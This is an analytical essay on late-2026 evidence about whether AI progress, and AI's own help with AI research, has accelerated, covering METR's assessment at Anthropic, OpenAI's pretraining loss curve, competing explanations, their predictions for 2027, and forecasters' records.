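Some progress cannot be explained by training to the test. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so the answer could not have leaked into any model's training data. Developers also could not have earned credit for it by satisfying a careless marking program. The proof rules out the simplest version of the objection, that AI only repeats answers it has already seen. It is weaker evidence about the curves, because one famous success shows the best that AI can do but not how reliably it does it.

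Two measures of AI capability also accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. If a flaw in one measure had caused its acceleration, the other should not have accelerated too.

This is reassuring only to the extent that the measures have different flaws. Averaging ten measures with errors of the same size would reduce the typical error by about two thirds if the errors were independent, but by only about 9% if they had a correlation of 0.8. AI measures probably share a good deal of error, because they tend to use tasks that a computer can mark, and companies train their models on similar tasks. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which could raise many scores at once without helping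 as much elsewhere.

A similar reply applies to the proofs. Reed makes an exception for text-based tasks, which include mathematics. A computer can also check a formal proof with little computation, so an AI can learn from its own attempts, as it does in programming. Ord says that much recent progress has depended on such automatic checks, and that performance may level off where there are none. A survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI similarly found that improvement was strongest where a formal checker judged the results and weakest where the AI judged its own work.

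Reed's view and his opponents' views both predict rapid progress in mathematics, so the proofs do not favour either side. Better evidence against him would be an AI that quickly outperformed experts in a field with slow, costly feedback, such as medicine or weapons design, after little practice in it.

AI research falls between these cases. An automated researcher can test inside the data centre whether a change makes training cheaper or lowers the loss on real text. It can't check there whether a question is worth studying or whether a higher score will be useful to people. Reed's argument is therefore compatible with a sharp speed-up in AI research, but it casts more doubt on how far the resulting AI would surpass people in everything else.

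### What a better measure would need

A measure has to use tasks that did not exist when the model was trained if it is to withstand the Goodhart objection. People who need the work should judge the results, and the tasks should include fields where results can't be checked automatically. The measure also has to apply the same standard to successive models, or nobody can tell whether the gap between scores and useful work is growing.

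The maintainers' experiment met some of these conditions, and a larger version could settle the questions it left open. About four times as many reviews would halve the standard error on the difference in growth rates, from 5.5 points a year to a little under three. The researchers would also need more models, since their result changed a lot when they left some out.

Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure but add others, including a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could test models before release. He designed this plan to slow AI development safely, but it would also help forecasters. A company can easily distort one number, but it would struggle to distort several that outsiders check, especially if some matter to its customers.

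However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Judging real work also takes time. A maintainer can review a piece of code in an afternoon, but a new drug needs years of trials. In a takeoff that lasted months, such slow results would arrive too late to be a warning, as would figures for world output. Forecasters would have to rely on quick tests that developers can game, and use the slower evidence from earlier models to estimate how far to trust those tests.

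## Whether AI's help with research has already changed the trend

AI already does part of the research at the leading companies. If its help matters, the companies' own measurements should show progress speeding up. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed such measurements in late 2026, and both show that progress sped up. But the two changes came at different dates and differ greatly in size, and people disagree about how much AI contributed to either.

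### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team took no payment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

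METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The estimate depends a good deal on how the analyst does the calculation:

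| Calculation | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

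A short record also makes it hard to tell a steeper slope from a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph with different sets of models and puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the change. If Anthropic's scores had instead jumped 14 points and then gone back to rising 15 a year, they would also have risen 29 points after one year. After two years, the rise would be 58 points with the steeper slope and 44 with the jump. Based on scores from the newest unreleased models, METR considered a lasting change more likely than a jump alone. But dprkay finds that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well.

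METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. People at Anthropic disagreed about the cause, with one researcher saying hiring was probably the biggest factor and another preferring a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

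Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said the details could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can therefore redraw the graph of test scores, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, reporting in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks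 from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect than the index shows. In informal polls in October, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run.

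METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem with an experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the comparison is between two AI models, it does not include whatever help Opus 4.6 already gave. The study was also a pilot with a single task, on which success is unusually easy to measure.

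Research also needs computing power, so making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Benjamin Todd's essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from earlier in 2026, cites an estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, not four times as they reported. Todd estimated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If the same relation holds for larger gains, with progress rising as a fixed power of productivity, doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a sixfold gain in productivity. That is more than the pilot found between two generations of AI and less than the staff reported, so neither figure rules out METR's conclusion.

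OpenAI's data on its own research are harder to reconcile with a large effect. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that researchers there used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July and changed about eight times as much code, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's best model was not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a clear effect at OpenAI too.

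This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence against a large effect. Researchers could be choosing better experiments or running bigger ones, and neither would show up in the count. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement and now try far more of them. If experiments at OpenAI have levelled off because computing power is scarce, its researchers have reached the bottleneck that could hold back a much larger AI workforce.

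### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which covers only the first stage of training, shows a much sharper change. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the figures because he thinks progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to them:

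| Period | Fall in loss per year | Rise in the typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 2% a year |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 17% a year |

The second slope is 7.1 times as steep as the first. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

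Any speed-up in loss is surprising, because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. These laws have the form

L = E + B/C^b

Here L is the loss, E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and B and b are constants. C is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose L starts 0.5 above E, b is 0.05 and effective compute grows tenfold every year. Each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between L and E, so the loss falls by 0.054 in the first year, 0.048 in the second and 0.043 in the third.

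To make the loss fall seven times as fast without changing the law, a developer would have to raise the yearly growth factor of effective compute to at least the seventh power. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to grow ten-million-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 17-fold. The size of the break is therefore much easier to explain if OpenAI's pretraining had been progressing unusually slowly before.

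OpenAI did not say how much computing power it used to train each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. He also mentions the share of code in the training data as an example of an unglamorous decision that can produce gains. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so training on a larger share of code could have lowered this loss without improving the models as much in other subjects.

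After Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, METR updated its analysis and noted that Anthropic's loss also seemed to be falling faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may look milder partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, not the levels, because Anthropic divides each word into more tokens, which makes its average loss look lower (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

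Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. This agrees with METR's finding that computing power did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but it does not show whether people or AI found the better algorithms. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it could also have contributed through experiments.

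Techkoll reports that two general measures of capability, Epoch AI's index and METR's own, show no break in early 2026 to match the sevenfold change in loss. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a research note of December 5. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they reason through a problem in a long output. OpenAI's gains came mainly from reasoning in some years and mainly from prediction in others. If one source of progress slowed as the other sped up, the total could have risen steadily. The break in loss would then reflect a change in where progress came from more than a change in its overall speed. The researchers offer this only as a possibility, but it is a good reason not to treat a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in AI progress.

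### Explanations that do not need AI researchers

Reinforcement learning could explain the acceleration at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running collection of short posts, responds to METR's findings by separating the companies' records. The near-doubling of pace in Epoch AI's index in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose new reasoning models then led the field. Progress in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the field did not double its pace twice, as it might have if reasoning models had caused the first acceleration and AI's help with research a second.

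Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 acceleration at OpenAI, because the assistants were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist asks why the later acceleration at Anthropic should need a different explanation, when large-scale reinforcement learning could account for both. One of the measures Epoch AI tested fits this view. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind.

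METR and nostalgebraist both think that factors other than AI's help were important in late 2025. They disagree about what kept Anthropic's progress fast through 2026, and METR's evidence for its view is mostly redacted. A company could also have sped up because of reinforcement learning, then kept up the pace with AI's help as the easiest gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

Whether those gains run out is a separate question. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post from the early period of reasoning models, suggests that the acceleration came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1% to 50% gives it fifty times as much, on top of any growth in the total. After that, the share can at most double. If the acceleration had stopped soon afterwards, it would have moved the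 longer trend forward by less than a year. But by nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's progress stayed roughly linear at the faster rate after 2024, which is evidence against a brief burst, at least at OpenAI.

The break in OpenAI's loss may have a simpler explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Spud, a model from around March 2026, dates from almost exactly when the fitted line bends, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could use the improvements and computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for another large training run. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks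 METR should have included it.

The other evidence makes gw's explanation quite plausible. It accounts for the flat years as well as the steep ones, the smaller change at Anthropic, and the difficulty of explaining such a large break with an ordinary scaling law. OpenAI's loss has fallen by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year since 2022, so the recent rate is only three or four times the long-run average. gw's explanation doesn't account for why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026.

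### What each explanation predicts for 2027

These explanations fit much the same past data but imply different results over the next year. The loss figures below apply only if OpenAI keeps measuring its models on the same text.

| Explanation | Anthropic's index in 2027 | OpenAI's loss in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increasingly speeds up research | Rises at more than twice the old rate | Falls by 0.156 a year or faster |
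| Each company sped up once through reinforcement learning | Stays near twice the old rate | No clear prediction |
| Reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost | Returns towards the old rate | No clear prediction |
| OpenAI released delayed pretraining work | No clear prediction | Slows towards 0.04 or 0.05 a year |
| Mythos caused a jump and a smaller change of slope | Rises at about 1.6 times the old rate | No clear prediction |

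More than one of these could be true, and one good or bad model would be weak evidence. OpenAI might also take longer than a year to use up its spare computing power, in which case loss could keep falling quickly even if gw is right. A better test would compare several generations of models from each company, along with the computing power and staff that went into them.

OpenAI expects faster progress. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. He also expects "further transformative capabilities" as loss enters the range from 0.70 to about 0.68. Starting from 0.9, roughly the loss of GPT-4o, reaching 0.70 would take about nine years at the old rate but fifteen months at the new one, or until around the middle of 2027 if counted from February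 2026. If OpenAI's loss were still far above 0.70 at the end of 2027, the straight line that begins in February 2026 would have failed too.

### How the forecasters have scored

In an essay from earlier in 2026, Todd discussed Mythos, which appeared to represent six months of progress in two. He thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run, and suggested testing this by watching whether the next one or two major models were also ahead of the trend. Later scores supported a lasting change more than a fluke, and METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Todd had considered a lasting change less likely, but had also said it was too early to tell.

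In October 2026 Todd reviewed eighteen months of other people's forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be only 32% by the end of the year. Models had reached 94% by September.

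This is a poor record for people who expected an early plateau, and it shows that even optimists can underestimate a trend that steepens. But the record mainly covers forecasts of test scores and revenue, which could be too low even if forecasts of AI's ability to do research on its own were too high.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes that case with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He compared the length of task that AI completed with 80% success in real work to the length that forecasters would infer from benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times the real-work figure at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. For the best model available on September 1, the benchmark-based figure was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes. The original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of a takeoff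 within a few years, was more than 100 times too high on the same comparison. Naam also found that the real-work figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than these forecasts had predicted.

His comparison is strong evidence against treating benchmark horizons as the length of research project that one can hand to an AI. It says less about growth because it covers only about four months. An 80% success standard is also demanding for messy work. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as missing files, an AI that failed even a few of the remaining tasks at each length would never meet the standard. Naam responds to this objection and to the suggestion that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Similar data from Anthropic would help settle the second point, and he criticises the company for not publishing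 them.

### What a twofold speed-up leaves open

The changes of slope are evidence against every forecast that assumed an earlier straight line would continue. Someone who extended Anthropic's old trend from October 2025 would have been almost a year behind actual progress after one year. There is no more reason to assume the new trend will continue than there was for the old one.

After a single change of slope, the index still rises steadily, which corresponds to exponential growth in the length of task AI can complete, as dprkay points out. Growth in task length would be faster than exponential if the slope kept increasing, but one change doesn't yet show that. If Anthropic keeps progressing at twice the old rate, the three years after October 2026 will bring six years' worth of progress at that old rate. If its pace is the same in the first year but then doubles each year, to four and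 then eight times the old rate, they will bring fourteen.

The speed-up is also weak evidence about whether returns to research exceed 1, the threshold for software feedback to sustain an acceleration. While AI is taking over a growing share of the work, research speeds up because more and faster workers are doing it. This can happen even if returns are below 1, but the pace would then start to fall once AI was doing all the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so AI was still far from doing all the work.

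The known limits also don't settle how long the speed-up will last. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. dprkay is less sure, partly because of cost. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use were each using at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, four more doublings would bring it to $12,000 a day for each of them. Cheaper models could delay the problem, but spending cannot keep doubling every five weeks for long. If the speed-up depends on researchers using ever more AI, how long it lasts will depend on how quickly each token becomes more useful.
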